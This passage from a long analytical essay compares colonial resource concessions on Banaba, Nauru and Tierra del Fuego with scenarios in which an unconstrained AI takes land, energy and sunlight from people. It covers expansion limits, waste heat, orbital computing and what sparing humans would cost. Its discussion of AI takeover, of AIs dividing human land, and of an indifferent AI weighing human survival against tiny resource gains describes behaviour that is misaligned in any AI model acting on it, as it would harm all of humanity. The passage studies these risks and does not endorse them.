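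Voters could have their governments reserve farmland for people, or tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing this. States have had to listen to their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a state funded by AI profits and policed by machines would need them much less. Their historical example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or other rents rather than from taxing its people, and can often ignore them. Concessions helped create such states, so their history is a reason to worry about host governments as well as companies.

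*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while human institutions weakened. The objection is reasonable as long as AI relies on power grids and chip factories that people run, since a society in serious trouble might not keep them going.

Oil income does not always have this effect. Norway already had a working parliament, courts and tax system when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. It has taxed the companies heavily and saved much of the money for its citizens. But the government still needed its people to pay most of its taxes and serve as soldiers, judges and officials. In the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, machines would do that work too.

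## What happened where the wanted resource was the land people lived on?

The closest cases to the atoms argument are Banaba and Nauru, two small neighboring islands in the central Pacific, and the sheep pastures of Tierra del Fuego, because outsiders there wanted ground that people already lived on or hunted over. Banaba's phosphate lay at the surface, in some places under houses and graves. The oil of Norway and Angola, by contrast, lay under the sea, so companies could take it without moving anyone.

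### Phosphate mining on Banaba

Banaba, which the British called Ocean Island, covers about six square kilometers and now belongs to Kiribati. About 500 people lived there in 1900. They ate mostly fish and the fruit of their coconut, pandanus and almond trees. Australia and New Zealand had no phosphate of their own and wanted the island's for fertilizer. It filled the spaces between tall pillars of coral limestone. Once miners had dug it out, only the pillars remained, and very little would grow among them.

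In May 1900 Albert Ellis, of the Pacific Islands Company, signed an agreement with "the king and natives" of Banaba that gave his company the island's phosphate for 999 years. The company agreed to pay £50 a year and not to dig where the islanders' fruit trees grew. But Banaba had no king, and the man who put his thumbprint on the document was an ordinary islander, according to Papers Past's *The Mouse That Roared in the Pacific*. Nobody could have signed for the whole island. *Consuming Ocean Island* (Teaiwa, 2015) explains that every Banaban man, woman and child owned separate plots and could trade them or give them away. Britain annexed the island in 1901.

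The company then acquired land from landowners one plot at a time. The Banabans first agreed to mining at particular sites, but later operators ignored their requests to limit its scale, according to ICAAD's *The Displacement and Dispossession of Banaba* (2023), a brief that argues the Banabans' case. Teaiwa, who is of Banaban descent, cites figures showing that the company made more than £1.75 million in profit between 1900 and 1913 and paid the Banabans less than £10,000 for land, trees and phosphate.

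In 1911 a member of the British Parliament asked whether officials had pressed Banabans to sell land and had ordered them out of their main village. The colonial secretary denied that officials had pressed them and said he knew of no such order (Hansard, 1911). By 1912 the landowners had met and unanimously refused to sell any more land. A Sydney newspaper article reprinted by Teaiwa reported their reasons sympathetically, but called it "inconceivable" that fewer than 500 people could hold up an export so valuable to everyone else, and described moving them to another island as a humane proposal.

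A compromise in 1913 gave the company more land in return for a royalty and a promise to replant the land it had mined. In 1920 the British, Australian and New Zealand governments bought the business and ran it through a board called the British Phosphate Commissioners, so the ruler was now also an owner, as in Leopold's Congo.

The commissioners soon wanted more land. In 1927 and 1928 Britain's official on the island offered £150 an acre, and the Banabans asked for £5,000. An acre yielded about £40,000 in mining proceeds, and even the regional high commissioner did not find the Banabans' price unreasonable, according to a speech in Hansard (1979). That price would have given the owners an eighth of the proceeds, though the commissioners had to pay for mining and shipping out of the rest. Instead, the colony passed a law in 1928 that let it take the land compulsorily and lease it to the commissioners.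 In the terms of the argument from concessions, the value of the land (*v*) was far above £150 an acre, and the law kept the cost of taking it (*c*) low by removing the owners' right to refuse.

The commissioners didn't need the Banabans as workers either. They brought in miners from the Gilbert and Ellice Islands, Japan and China.

### The removal to Rabi

In 1942 the colonial administration bought Rabi, an island in Fiji about 2,600 kilometers from Banaba, as a second home for the Banabans, using money from their royalty fund. Japanese forces occupied Banaba that August. Many islanders died during the occupation, and the Japanese sent most of the others to camps on Nauru, Kosrae and the Gilbert Islands.

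After the war, one of the commissioners' ships collected the survivors and landed 1,005 people on Rabi on December 15, 1945. Of these, 703 were Banabans and almost all the rest were Gilbertese. Officials had told them that the war had left their villages uninhabitable, and that they could decide after two years whether to go back. In 1947 about 85 percent voted to stay on Rabi.

The vote is weak evidence of consent, because people were choosing between a settlement they had begun to build and an island where they no longer had houses. Brookings' *Relocation Across Borders* reports that the Banabans say they were forced to move, and contrasts them with people from Vaitupu, in what is now Tuvalu, who chose to buy and settle a nearby Fijian island two years later. War damage was a reason to leave, but the commissioners soon had a large workforce living on Banaba again, so the damage did not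 make the island uninhabitable for long. With the Banabans gone, the commissioners could mine all of the phosphate, including what lay under the villages.

Miners finished in 1979, having stripped an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the surface. A few hundred people live there today, largely as caretakers.

The Banabans sued in London in 1971. The issues in *Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)* (The Law Reports, 1977) included whether the British Crown was a trustee for the islanders and whether the commissioners had to replant the land. The judge, Robert Megarry, decided that the Crown's duty was a governmental one that courts could not enforce, although the colony's own law had said that royalties were held "in trust". He found that the commissioners had broken their promise to replant, but awarded only small damages. An MP quoted in Hansard (1977) said Megarry had left it to the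 British government to put right "a very great wrong". The three governments offered A$10 million, which the Banabans accepted in 1981.

### Nauru

The same commissioners mined Nauru, an island of 21 square kilometers about 300 kilometers to the west. After the First World War, Australia governed it on behalf of all three countries, first under the League of Nations and later under the United Nations. During the Second World War, Japanese forces deported more than two-thirds of the Nauruans to Truk, in Micronesia, and by 1945 the number of Nauruans had fallen by almost a third, according to the Republic of Nauru's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989). But the survivors returned to Nauru.

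Twenty years later, a visiting mission described the island in the United Nations' *Report on Nauru* (1965). Miners had wholly or partly worked out 24 percent of the land, another 43 percent held phosphate they had not yet mined, and 33 percent had no phosphate. Most people lived on a narrow coastal belt around the phosphate plateau. The 2,661 Nauruans had free schools and hospitals and paid no taxes. Only 143 of them worked in the phosphate industry, which employed about 1,500 people.

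Australia, the United Nations and the Nauruans' own leaders had expected for years that the population would eventually have to leave Nauru. In 1960 Australia, New Zealand and Britain offered Nauruans citizenship and homes in any of the three countries. The elected Nauruan council rejected the offer because it would scatter its people among much larger populations, and asked for another island instead. Australia then proposed to buy Curtis Island, just off the Queensland coast, and hand it over with houses, electricity and water, at a cost of about £10 million.

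The Nauruans thought Curtis Island was a suitable place to live. They were willing to leave defense and quarantine to Australia, but they wanted to be a separate nation with its own citizenship and laws. Australia refused to give up sovereignty over the island, which was part of Queensland. In August 1964 the council ended the talks and said its people would stay on Nauru.

The council then asked for imported soil to cover the mined land. According to the Government of Australia's (1993) written defense to the International Court of Justice, the commissioners calculated that this would take 90 million tons, and that leveling the pillars and spreading the soil over the whole phosphate area would cost £128 million. That was almost thirteen times the estimate for moving everyone to Curtis Island. In 1966, a committee of experts acceptable to both sides concluded that refilling the land was impracticable.

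Nauru became independent in January 1968, and its government ran the mines itself from 1970. About a third of the phosphate land had been mined by July 1967, and most of the rest was mined under Nauruan control. For a time Nauru was one of the richest countries in the world per person, but it lost much of the money in bad investments. McAdam (2016) writes in *How the entire nation of Nauru almost moved to Queensland* that limestone pillars now cover 90 percent of the land. This is hard to reconcile with the United Nations' finding that a third of the island had no phosphate, but the damage is enormous on either figure.

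In 1989 Nauru took Australia to the International Court of Justice over the land mined before July 1967. *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (International Court of Justice, 1993) records that the court rejected all but one of Australia's preliminary objections in 1992. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, before the court decided whether Australia had owed Nauru any restoration. The Nauruans, who had a state of their own, got more than ten times as much as the Banabans had.

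### What let the Nauruans stay

Most Nauruans lived beside the phosphate rather than on top of it. Defending itself in a lawsuit, Australia said the phosphate lands had hardly any economic use apart from mining. It had an obvious reason to say this, but its government scientists had written in 1965 that the land had apparently never been productive. On Banaba, by contrast, mining all of the phosphate meant digging up the villages.

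Nauru also had a different legal status. Australia had to report on it to the United Nations, which sent missions every few years, heard complaints and supported the Nauruans' right to self-government. Prime Minister Robert Menzies said publicly in 1961 that resettlement was "their decision alone". The Banabans were subjects of an ordinary British colony, and no international body had a similar role there. United Nations supervision gave the Nauruans the power to refuse resettlement, although the 1962 mission called it unavoidable and the 1965 mission still wanted the search for a new home to continue.

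It also mattered that the Nauruans were still living on their island when they refused to leave. The Banabans had already been removed from Ocean Island during the war, so nobody had to evict them in 1945. To remove the Nauruans in 1964, Australia would have had to evict several thousand people while the United Nations watched. The Nauruan leaders had also learned from their neighbors' experience. In their memorandum to the 1965 mission, they recalled that they began proposing a future home after watching "the inevitable thing" happen on Ocean Island.

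The two islands make a good comparison because they had the same owner, the same mineral and mostly imported workers. The commissioners were no kinder to one people than to the other. But Nauru was more than three times as large and differed from Banaba in its coast, its legal status and its experience after the war. With only two islands, we can't say which of these differences was decisive.

### Sheep farming in Tierra del Fuego

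The Selk'nam lived on the main island of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where they hunted guanacos, wild relatives of the llama. Chile and Argentina divided the island between them in 1881. Chile began leasing pasture to sheep companies in 1883, and in 1890 it granted just over a million hectares to the businessman José Nogueira for twenty years. That was about a third of the Chilean side and a fifth of the whole island. The Sociedad Explotadora de Tierra del Fuego, which his widow's family helped to found, took over the land in 1893. Large ranches also spread across the Argentine side.

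Sheep need grass, so the ranchers wanted nearly all of the open country in the north, rather than just enough land for a mine and a railway. They fenced it and drove off the guanacos, so the Selk'nam began to hunt the sheep instead. The ranchers then treated the Selk'nam as a threat to the flocks.

Estimates of the Selk'nam population around 1880 mostly range from 2,000 to 4,000. The missionary and ethnographer Martin Gusinde counted 279 in 1919, a fall of 86 to 93 percent. By 1930, about 100 remained. Their descendants survive, and Chile legally recognized the Selk'nam as one of its Indigenous peoples in 2023.

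The Selk'nam died from several causes, and no reliable count separates them. Ranch employees shot many, and witnesses described ranches paying a bounty for each person killed, often put at one pound sterling. A judge in the Chilean port of Punta Arenas investigated the abuses from 1895, but no ranch owner went to prison. Other Selk'nam starved after losing the guanacos and the land.

Deportation was a separate policy. Chile let missionaries from the Salesians, a Catholic order, use Dawson Island, across a channel from the ranches. The Explotadora paid the missionaries a pound for each person they took in. In 1895 officials also brought 165 Selk'nam to Punta Arenas and distributed them among households there. The missionaries wanted to protect people from the hunters, but they housed them in crowded buildings, where tuberculosis and other infections killed hundreds. By the time the mission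 closed in 1911, only a few dozen people were left. Nobody intended those deaths, but far fewer people would have died if they had been free to live in small, scattered bands.

If witnesses were right about the bounty, some ranchers paid one pound for each Selk'nam, whether dead or on Dawson Island. The owners wanted the pasture empty and did not much mind how that happened, which is close to what we would expect from an indifferent party.

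Other killings are harder to explain this way. Hunting parties followed families far from the flocks, and shot women and children as well as the men who raided. A purely commercial owner would have stopped when a chase cost more than the sheep it was likely to save. Many settlers also regarded the Selk'nam as savages with no claim to live, which is contempt rather than indifference. We can't tell how much of the killing came from contempt, because killing people who had not yet raided also protected sheep. The Bridges family, who ranched in the Argentine part of the island, employed Selk'nam as shearers and let them live on the land, so the sheep business did not require extermination.

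An AI with no feelings about people would lack the settlers' contempt, and so would have one less reason to kill. It would also lack the concern that led some missionaries to defend the people whose land was being taken.

### Wanting land and wanting labor

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known general account of such cases in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Colonizers who wanted native people to work for them needed them alive and nearby. Wolfe argued that because settlers wanted the land itself, they tended to eliminate the people on it, whatever the settlers thought of those people. He wrote that the main motive was access to territory, not race or religion.

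Wolfe used "elimination" to mean the end of a people as a separate society with a claim to its land. Settlers could do this by killing, but also by removing children, dividing shared land into private plots or absorbing people into the settler population. Under this definition, the citizenship that the three governments offered in 1960 could have eliminated the Nauruans as a people without harming any of them. Their council objected to the offer on much the same grounds.

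Wolfe supported his distinction with the way Americans classified race, which served the interests of the people who made the rules. A person with any known African ancestry counted as Black, which under slavery gave owners more slaves. Native Americans with white ancestors, by contrast, often counted as less Native, which left fewer people with claims to land.

In *The Rest of Us* (2017), the historian Robin D. G. Kelley argued that Wolfe's division fits South Africa badly, since settlers there wanted both the land and the labor. A 1913 law reserved only about 7 percent of the country for Black South Africans, who were most of its people. The settlers did not eliminate Black South Africans, but they took most of the land even though white-owned farms and mines depended on Black workers.

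A defender of Wolfe can reply that he was describing what each interest tends to produce, and that both interests can be present at once. Wolfe acknowledged that Australian ranchers often relied on Aboriginal workers. South Africa supports part of his argument, since the settlers who took the land did not exterminate the people whose labor they needed. But Kelley is right that a single choice between land and labor is too simple, and it is better to treat them as two separate questions.

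| | Outsiders needed the residents' labor | Outsiders did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted most of the land** | South Africa: people lost most of their land and worked for those who took it | Banaba and Tierra del Fuego: people went into exile or died |
| **Wanted a small part** | United Fruit and Firestone: most people were not employees and kept their land | Offshore oil in Angola: most people never met an oil worker |

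Nauru falls between the two right-hand boxes, because the commissioners wanted two-thirds of the island but very little of the coast. The Congo does not fit easily either, because Abir wanted rubber from most of the forest but needed the villagers to collect it.

The table also leaves out what the residents could do. Critics of Wolfe often object that he makes elimination look automatic, when many Indigenous peoples fought, bargained or sued and are still there. The Nauruans' refusal, for example, worked partly because others were prepared to respect it, which an unconstrained AI would not have to do.

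### Why a sample of enclaves is misleading

A place counts as an enclave only if there is a country around it. Mining on Banaba left no surrounding country, and writers discuss the island under headings such as displacement and colonialism. Tierra del Fuego usually appears in histories of genocide. Someone who reads only about enclaves will therefore find mostly companies that used a small area, partly because that is what "enclave" means.

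Suppose companies start 100 concessions. In 90 of them, the resource is confined to a few sites, and most residents carry on as before. In the other 10, it lies under everyone's homes, and the companies clear the whole place. A historian who studies only the first 90 will conclude that concessions never displace a whole population, when in fact 10 percent do. But for a company whose resource always lies under people's homes, the relevant rate is the 100 percent found in the other 10 concessions.

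These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled a full list of concessions that would let us calculate real ones. The cases in this section have the opposite bias, since Banaba and Tierra del Fuego are well known for how badly their inhabitants fared. They help show what happens when outsiders want inhabited land, but not how often outsiders want it.

There are very few cases to draw on. *Lessons from planned relocation and resettlement in the past* (McAdam, 2015) mentions only three comparable cases of whole communities moving across borders, all in the mid-twentieth-century Pacific, and one of those communities, the people of Vaitupu, chose to go. Phosphate companies also mined two other Pacific islands, Angaur and Makatea, and both still have residents. A wider search would add towns cleared for open-pit mines and valleys flooded for dams, though a state that moves its own citizens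 usually has some reason to keep them alive.

On Banaba and in Tierra del Fuego, the outsiders wanted nearly all of the land that people used and could get others to do the work. No government with power over the outsiders was willing to stop them. Removal was also easier because they could cheaply send people to another island, Rabi for the Banabans and Dawson Island for the people of Tierra del Fuego. On Rabi, at least, the people survived. Nauru differed mainly in that its coast had no phosphate and the islanders' refusal to leave carried weight with the United Nations and Australia.

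An unconstrained AI would not need the residents' labor, and by definition nobody could restrain it. It would also have less reason to resettle them, as the Banabans were resettled on Rabi, because any habitable land would receive sunlight that the AI could use. People could still stay where they were, as the Nauruans did, if the AI had no use for the places where they lived.

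## Would an expanding AI stop, or take its resources from space?

Nauru's people kept their coast because it held no phosphate. An AI might likewise leave most inhabited land alone if it stopped growing early or grew mostly in space. Concession companies did stop growing. By 1930 Firestone had cleared less than 6 percent of the land it could lease, and United Fruit farmed less than a tenth of the land it held in Costa Rica.

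### What kept enclaves small

Most concession companies sold one product, and selling more of it eventually lowered the price. Suppose a company can sell 10 million bunches of bananas a year at $1 each, but has to cut the price to 40 cents to sell 20 million. Doubling its output would reduce its revenue from $10 million to $8 million, even before paying for the extra land and workers.

Companies also had to raise money for each new well or railroad, and then get a bulky product to a port. D'Arcy's drillers nearly ran out of money before they found oil. A banana farm too far from the railroad was worth little because the fruit spoiled on the way. Anglo-Persian had no reason to occupy places where it did not expect to find oil.

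An AI that built its own factories would escape most of these limits. It would use its electricity and computers instead of selling them, so it could not flood a market. It would not need investors, because its factories could build more factories. In *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on how a civilization might spread between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that size alone would not make a project impossible for such machines, given enough time and energy.

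Location would still matter somewhat. Copper comes mostly from a limited number of large deposits, and a shortage of one material could hold up everything else for years. But ordinary rock contains iron, aluminum and silicon almost everywhere, and sunlight reaches the Earth's whole surface. An AI that ran short of copper could also switch to aluminum for many purposes, whereas United Fruit needed land where bananas would grow.

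### Could an AI have enough?

An AI might stop growing because it had all it wanted. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gives this as a reason not to be very afraid of superintelligence in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*. He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own utility function could give itself a goal that it can fully meet, and would then have no use for endless land or energy. Such an AI would not fit economists' usual assumption that people always prefer to have a little more of something. Smith suggests deliberately giving fairly smart AIs this ability, so that one could turn itself into a "harmless stoner."

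However, the AI would use its existing goals to decide whether to rewrite them. An AI that wants paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it became content, so it would have a reason to leave its goals alone. Smith's idea works better for an AI that wants a high value on some internal signal, such as a reward score, because it could set that signal to the maximum. But that AI might still want to keep the signal on as long as possible.

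Smith also points out that people in rich societies have shifted from buying goods to buying services, which he thinks reduces their burden on the Earth. This is some evidence that wants can level off, but humanity's total energy use has roughly doubled since 1980.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI would probably never have enough resources. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare two kinds of human wants. People desperately want oxygen when they lack it, but hardly anyone stockpiles it. The desire for wealth or a better world is much harder to satisfy, so someone with both kinds of wants can always use more resources. An AI with many goals would be in the same position if even one of them had no limit.

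Suppose an AI has 20 separate goals, and each has a 90 percent chance of being fully satisfiable with modest resources. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are fully satisfiable with modest resources is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

An AI might keep expanding even if it had only a single modest goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. After painting it, the AI could use more resources to make more certain that the car was red, and to build defenses to stop anyone from ever repainting it. They think an AI that wanted to protect something forever could prepare to defend it against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

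This is a good argument about an indifferent AI, since even a tiny gain in certainty justifies using a field if the AI loses nothing it values. But expansion can put a goal at risk. An AI that built a million copies of itself to guard the car would have to trust that none of them would develop other plans, and it might provoke another AI into attacking. If expanding would endanger the car more than protect it, the AI would do better to stay small.

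The argument also assumes that the AI keeps looking for improvements, however slight. Designers could try to build an AI that accepts any result above some threshold and stops there. That would remove the pressure to expand, but the AI might still use a destructive method to reach the threshold if that was the first one it found.

### If only one AI keeps growing

If there were many AIs, most might be content with their size while one kept expanding. Suppose 100 AIs start with one unit of industry each, and 99 stay the same size while the other doubles every year. After six years, the expanding AI has 64 units and the rest have 99 between them. After seven years it has 128, more than all the others combined. One expanding AI could therefore be enough to bring about the outcome the atoms argument predicts, but only if the others did nothing to stop it for most of those seven years.

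They might well act sooner. An AI that is content with what it has still wants to keep it, and could see that another AI doubling every year would soon be able to take it. Factories growing this fast on Earth would be hard to hide. If the ninety-nine AIs agreed on a limit in the second or third year, they could easily enforce it.

The contented AIs might not agree to stop an expanding one, because each would prefer to leave the fighting to the others. Expansion among the asteroids would also be harder to detect, and the contented AIs would need sensors and perhaps weapons across the solar system to guard against it. They might have to expand a great deal themselves to prevent another AI from expanding.

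Even if other AIs stopped the expanding AI, that might not help people, because those AIs would be defending only their own holdings. They could still divide human land among themselves, as Britain and Russia divided Persia.

### Waste heat

If no rival stopped an AI from expanding, heat would eventually limit its growth on Earth. Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

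Humans use about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter to the disk that the Earth presents to the Sun, for a total of about 173,500 terawatts. The Earth reflects just under 30 percent of this and absorbs the remaining 122,000 terawatts or so.

The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. If waste heat adds a fraction *f* to the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the new temperature is approximately

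*T*(new) = *T*(old) × (1 + *f*)^(1/4)

The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. When *f* is 1 percent, the formula gives 288 × 1.01^(1/4) = 288.7 kelvins, a warming of 0.7°C.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Estimated warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 terawatts | 5.9 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 12,200 terawatts | 9.3 | 7°C |
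| 100% | 122,000 terawatts | 12.6 | 54°C |

These temperatures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. One percent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square meter. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square meter, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3°C. At that rate, the warming in the first row of the table should be nearly 2°C. In the last row, the oceans would probably boil away. The formula also assumes that the heat is spread evenly over the planet, and it leaves out the decades that the oceans take to warm up.

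The table applies to energy from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, or to power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add little heat because they mostly use light that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so an AI that relied on them would run out of land before heat became a problem. The AI could cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, but canceling the heat in the table's second row would deprive crops of about a tenth of their light.

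If human energy use kept growing at the pace of the past few decades, it would take more than 250 years to reach the first row. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the first row in six years, the second in a little over nine and the third in under thirteen. Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 (O'Callaghan 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*), an average of about 0.047 terawatts. An AI that started from that level would need nearly 15 doublings to reach the first row, rather than six.

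Heat would eventually give the AI a reason of its own to stop building on Earth, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But chips routinely run at 70°C or more, while people die within hours in very humid air at 35°C. Much of the planet could therefore become uninhabitable for people before the warming was a serious problem for the AI.

### Why an AI might prefer space

In space an AI could keep adding radiators as it grew, and it would find far more energy there, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said in a talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) that AIs would notice that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere." He expects them to spread across the galaxy. Earlier that year he had told the Guardian that AI would see little point in "getting stuck to our bit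 of the biosphere," as Axios reported.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock adds, in the extract from his 2026 book that Live Science published, that people need a thin, wet layer at the Earth's surface, while AI does best in a cold vacuum and has trouble with water. He thinks the Earth's main attractions for an AI would be the people on it and the materials they dig up. Stock does not expect humans to be able to defend themselves. He describes how an AI could make everyone depend on it and then switch itself off, so his argument is reassuring only if the AI has no wish to get rid of us.

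Stock is only partly right about the vacuum. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer there has to radiate all its heat. At 60°C, an ideal panel radiates about 1.4 kilowatts per square meter from its two sides combined. A 150-kilowatt satellite would need a panel of nearly 110 square meters, not counting the heat it absorbs from the Sun. Cooling is therefore possible but expensive.

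Smith proposes speeding up the development of space so that AIs and humans compete less for the same resources. This would help most with an AI that wanted limited resources, since it might get everything it needed in orbit. An AI without such limits would still pose the chimpanzee problem, because it could use both the Earth and everything else.

Even so, an AI cannot build everything at once, so Smith's proposal has some force. Suppose a factory yields 10 units a year at a site in space and 6 on someone's farm. The AI would send all its factories to space until the remaining sites there yielded less than 6. Until then, the cost of taking the farm (*c*) includes the 10 units the same factory could have produced elsewhere, which is more than the farm is worth (*v*). The farmer is safe until the good sites run out or building another factory takes the AI almost no resources, which might not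 take long if growth is rapid.

Mining elsewhere could also save energy, since lifting a kilogram away from the Earth takes at least 63 megajoules, about seven times as much as lifting it off Mercury. So an AI that wanted material in space would not need to dig up the Earth, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear it would do. It could send a few machines and have them build more. But it would begin on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip factories already are, and expanding these for a few years might be the fastest way to get started.

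### Computing in orbit in late 2026

Companies have begun to move computing into space, though on a tiny scale. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite the size of a small fridge with an advanced Nvidia chip on board. Google launched its own prototype on October 1, 2026. It carries four of Google's AI chips but generates at most 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

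Radiation is a problem as well as heat. Google's tests on the ground suggest that its chips would make roughly one error in a million operations when answering users' requests. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that this is too unreliable for large training runs, which use thousands of chips for months.

SpaceX has a much bigger plan, called Starmind, for up to a million data-center satellites. The US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch them on November 25, 2026. According to *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers in space* (Riley, 2026), SpaceX will lose the license unless it has one satellite working by November 2033 and all million by 2040. The agency has so far accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 kilometers, and four of the six planned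 altitude bands are higher than that. Elon Musk says the first satellite could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. Amazon, which opposed the application, called the project "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan."

SpaceX designed its first orbital data center model to use 150 kilowatts, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). A million of them would use 0.15 terawatts, about three times the average power use of all the world's data centers combined in 2024, but less than 1 percent of human energy use.

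If the satellites lasted five years, as Google expects of its own, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 of them every day. People on Earth would have to mine the materials, make the chips and launch the rockets. Orbital computing can reduce competition for electricity and land around data centers, much as offshore drilling kept oil companies out of people's way, but it does not yet make AI independent of the Earth. If an AI later escaped human control, it could also use the rockets and orbital factories that faster space development had produced, a drawback that Smith's proposal does not address.

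### Collecting the Sun's output

Solar collectors close to the Sun could harm people more than satellites orbiting the Earth, because the collectors might block the light that crops need.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to build enough collectors to capture nearly all of the Sun's output. They wanted to show how easily a civilization could spread, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens, and were not writing about a hostile AI. They calculated that launching probes toward every galaxy within reach would take about six hours of the Sun's energy, which the collectors would supply.

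Their design takes the planet Mercury apart and turns half of its mass into a swarm of separate collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. A sphere with that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square meters, so each square meter of collector can weigh 3.9 kilograms, about as much as a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines on Mercury start with one square kilometer of solar panels, which receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. They assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of the usable power, 0.3 gigawatts, goes into launching material. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, the machines can launch about 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tons in five years. Half of that would make about 670 square kilometers of new collectors, which send power back to Mercury so that the machines can launch more. Six rounds of growth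 at that rate would be enough to surround the Sun.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in a little over 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The result does not depend much on the details. Even if each round were a hundred times less productive, the work would take about a century.

It does depend on machines that can mine, refine, build and launch without human help, and nobody has made a factory like that. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention a much more cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe that would need 500 years to make one copy. At that pace, people would have thousands of years before the collectors made any difference.

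On the faster schedule, the Earth would get little warning. Most of the darkening would come between about year 32 and year 36, because the design allows five years to turn the material from Mercury into collectors and move them into place. If the material blocked sunlight as soon as it left Mercury, the Earth would receive almost normal light for 27 years, lose a few percent in the next year, and lose most of the rest by year 31. Until about year 32, the AI would appear to be doing what Schmidhuber and Stock predict.

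The Earth might not freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, though Soares expects it to. The collectors would have to get rid of the energy they absorbed, much of it as infrared radiation, and some of that would warm the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. But plants cannot grow on infrared light, so outdoor farming would end either way. The AI could prevent this by leaving a narrow gap between the collectors for the Earth's sunlight. That would take very little of the Sun's output, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that.

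## How little would it cost to spare humans, and would an AI pay it?

Leaving a gap in the solar collectors for the Earth's sunlight would cost an AI less than a billionth of the Sun's output. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 1.496 × 10¹¹ meters. The Earth intercepts a disk of that light with a radius *R* of about 6.37 × 10⁶ meters. Its share is the area of the disk divided by the area of the sphere:

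π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ (2.13 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for this much sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, but he won't send it to a stranger merely because he would hardly notice the loss.

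The comparison shows that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want at all, but it doesn't show whether an AI would want people alive. Yudkowsky offers it only as a reply to people who think the size of the solar system would protect us even from an AI that didn't care. He adds that if an AI did care, the solar system would not need to be large. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food would take far more.

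### Delay costs more than sunlight

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accepts Yudkowsky's basic point. If AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks preventing those deaths would require the AIs to give up so little that a very small motive would be enough.

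In his view, most of the AI's loss from sparing humans would come from delay. The universe is expanding, so every year some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured in today's distances, that limit shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of everything within reach. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $31 for a year's delay and $2.60 for a month's.

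The AI would lose far less by letting people keep the Sun afterward than it would from the delay. It would be giving up one star out of the more than 10²⁰ in the galaxies within reach.

Greenblatt distinguishes three things an AI might preserve. The cheapest is uploads, which are computer simulations of people's brains, made by scanning them.

| What the AI preserves | Estimated delay | Estimated share of all resources | The same share of $170 billion |
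|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Under three years, probably under one | Less than a billionth | Less than $170 |
| Living people, in shelters | Very likely under a year, probably under a month | Well under a billionth | Well under $170 |
| Uploads only | Similar to shelters | Perhaps a trillionth | 17 cents |

The last row doesn't quite fit what Greenblatt wrote in the comments, that the delays for shelters and uploads seemed comparable because the AI would have to round people up either way. If so, uploads can't save the AI much compared with shelters.

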